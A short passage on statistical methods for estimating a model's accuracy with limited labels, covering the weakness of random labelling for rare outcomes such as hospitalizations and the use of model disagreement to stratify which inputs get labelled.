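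Random labelling works less well for rare outcomes. About 3% of the veterans in the CAN data were hospitalized or died, so a random sample of 400 would contain around 12 such cases. If the algorithm flagged half of them, the estimated share of cases caught would have a standard error of 14 percentage points. Hospitalizations and deaths also can't be labelled until they happen, whereas a radiologist can read last week's scans today.

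A team can use disagreement to choose which inputs to label, which can give a more precise accuracy estimate from the same number of labels. Suppose the members disagree on 10% of inputs, and the model is right on half of those and on 94.4% of the rest, for an overall accuracy of 90%. If the team draws about 78 of its 400 labels from the inputs with disagreement and 322 from the others, then weights the two results by their shares of traffic, the standard error falls from 1.5 to 1.3 points. Random sampling would need about 550 labels to reach the same precision. If disagreement is a poor guide to errors, the estimate is still valid because the team labels a random sample of each group, but the gain in precision disappears.
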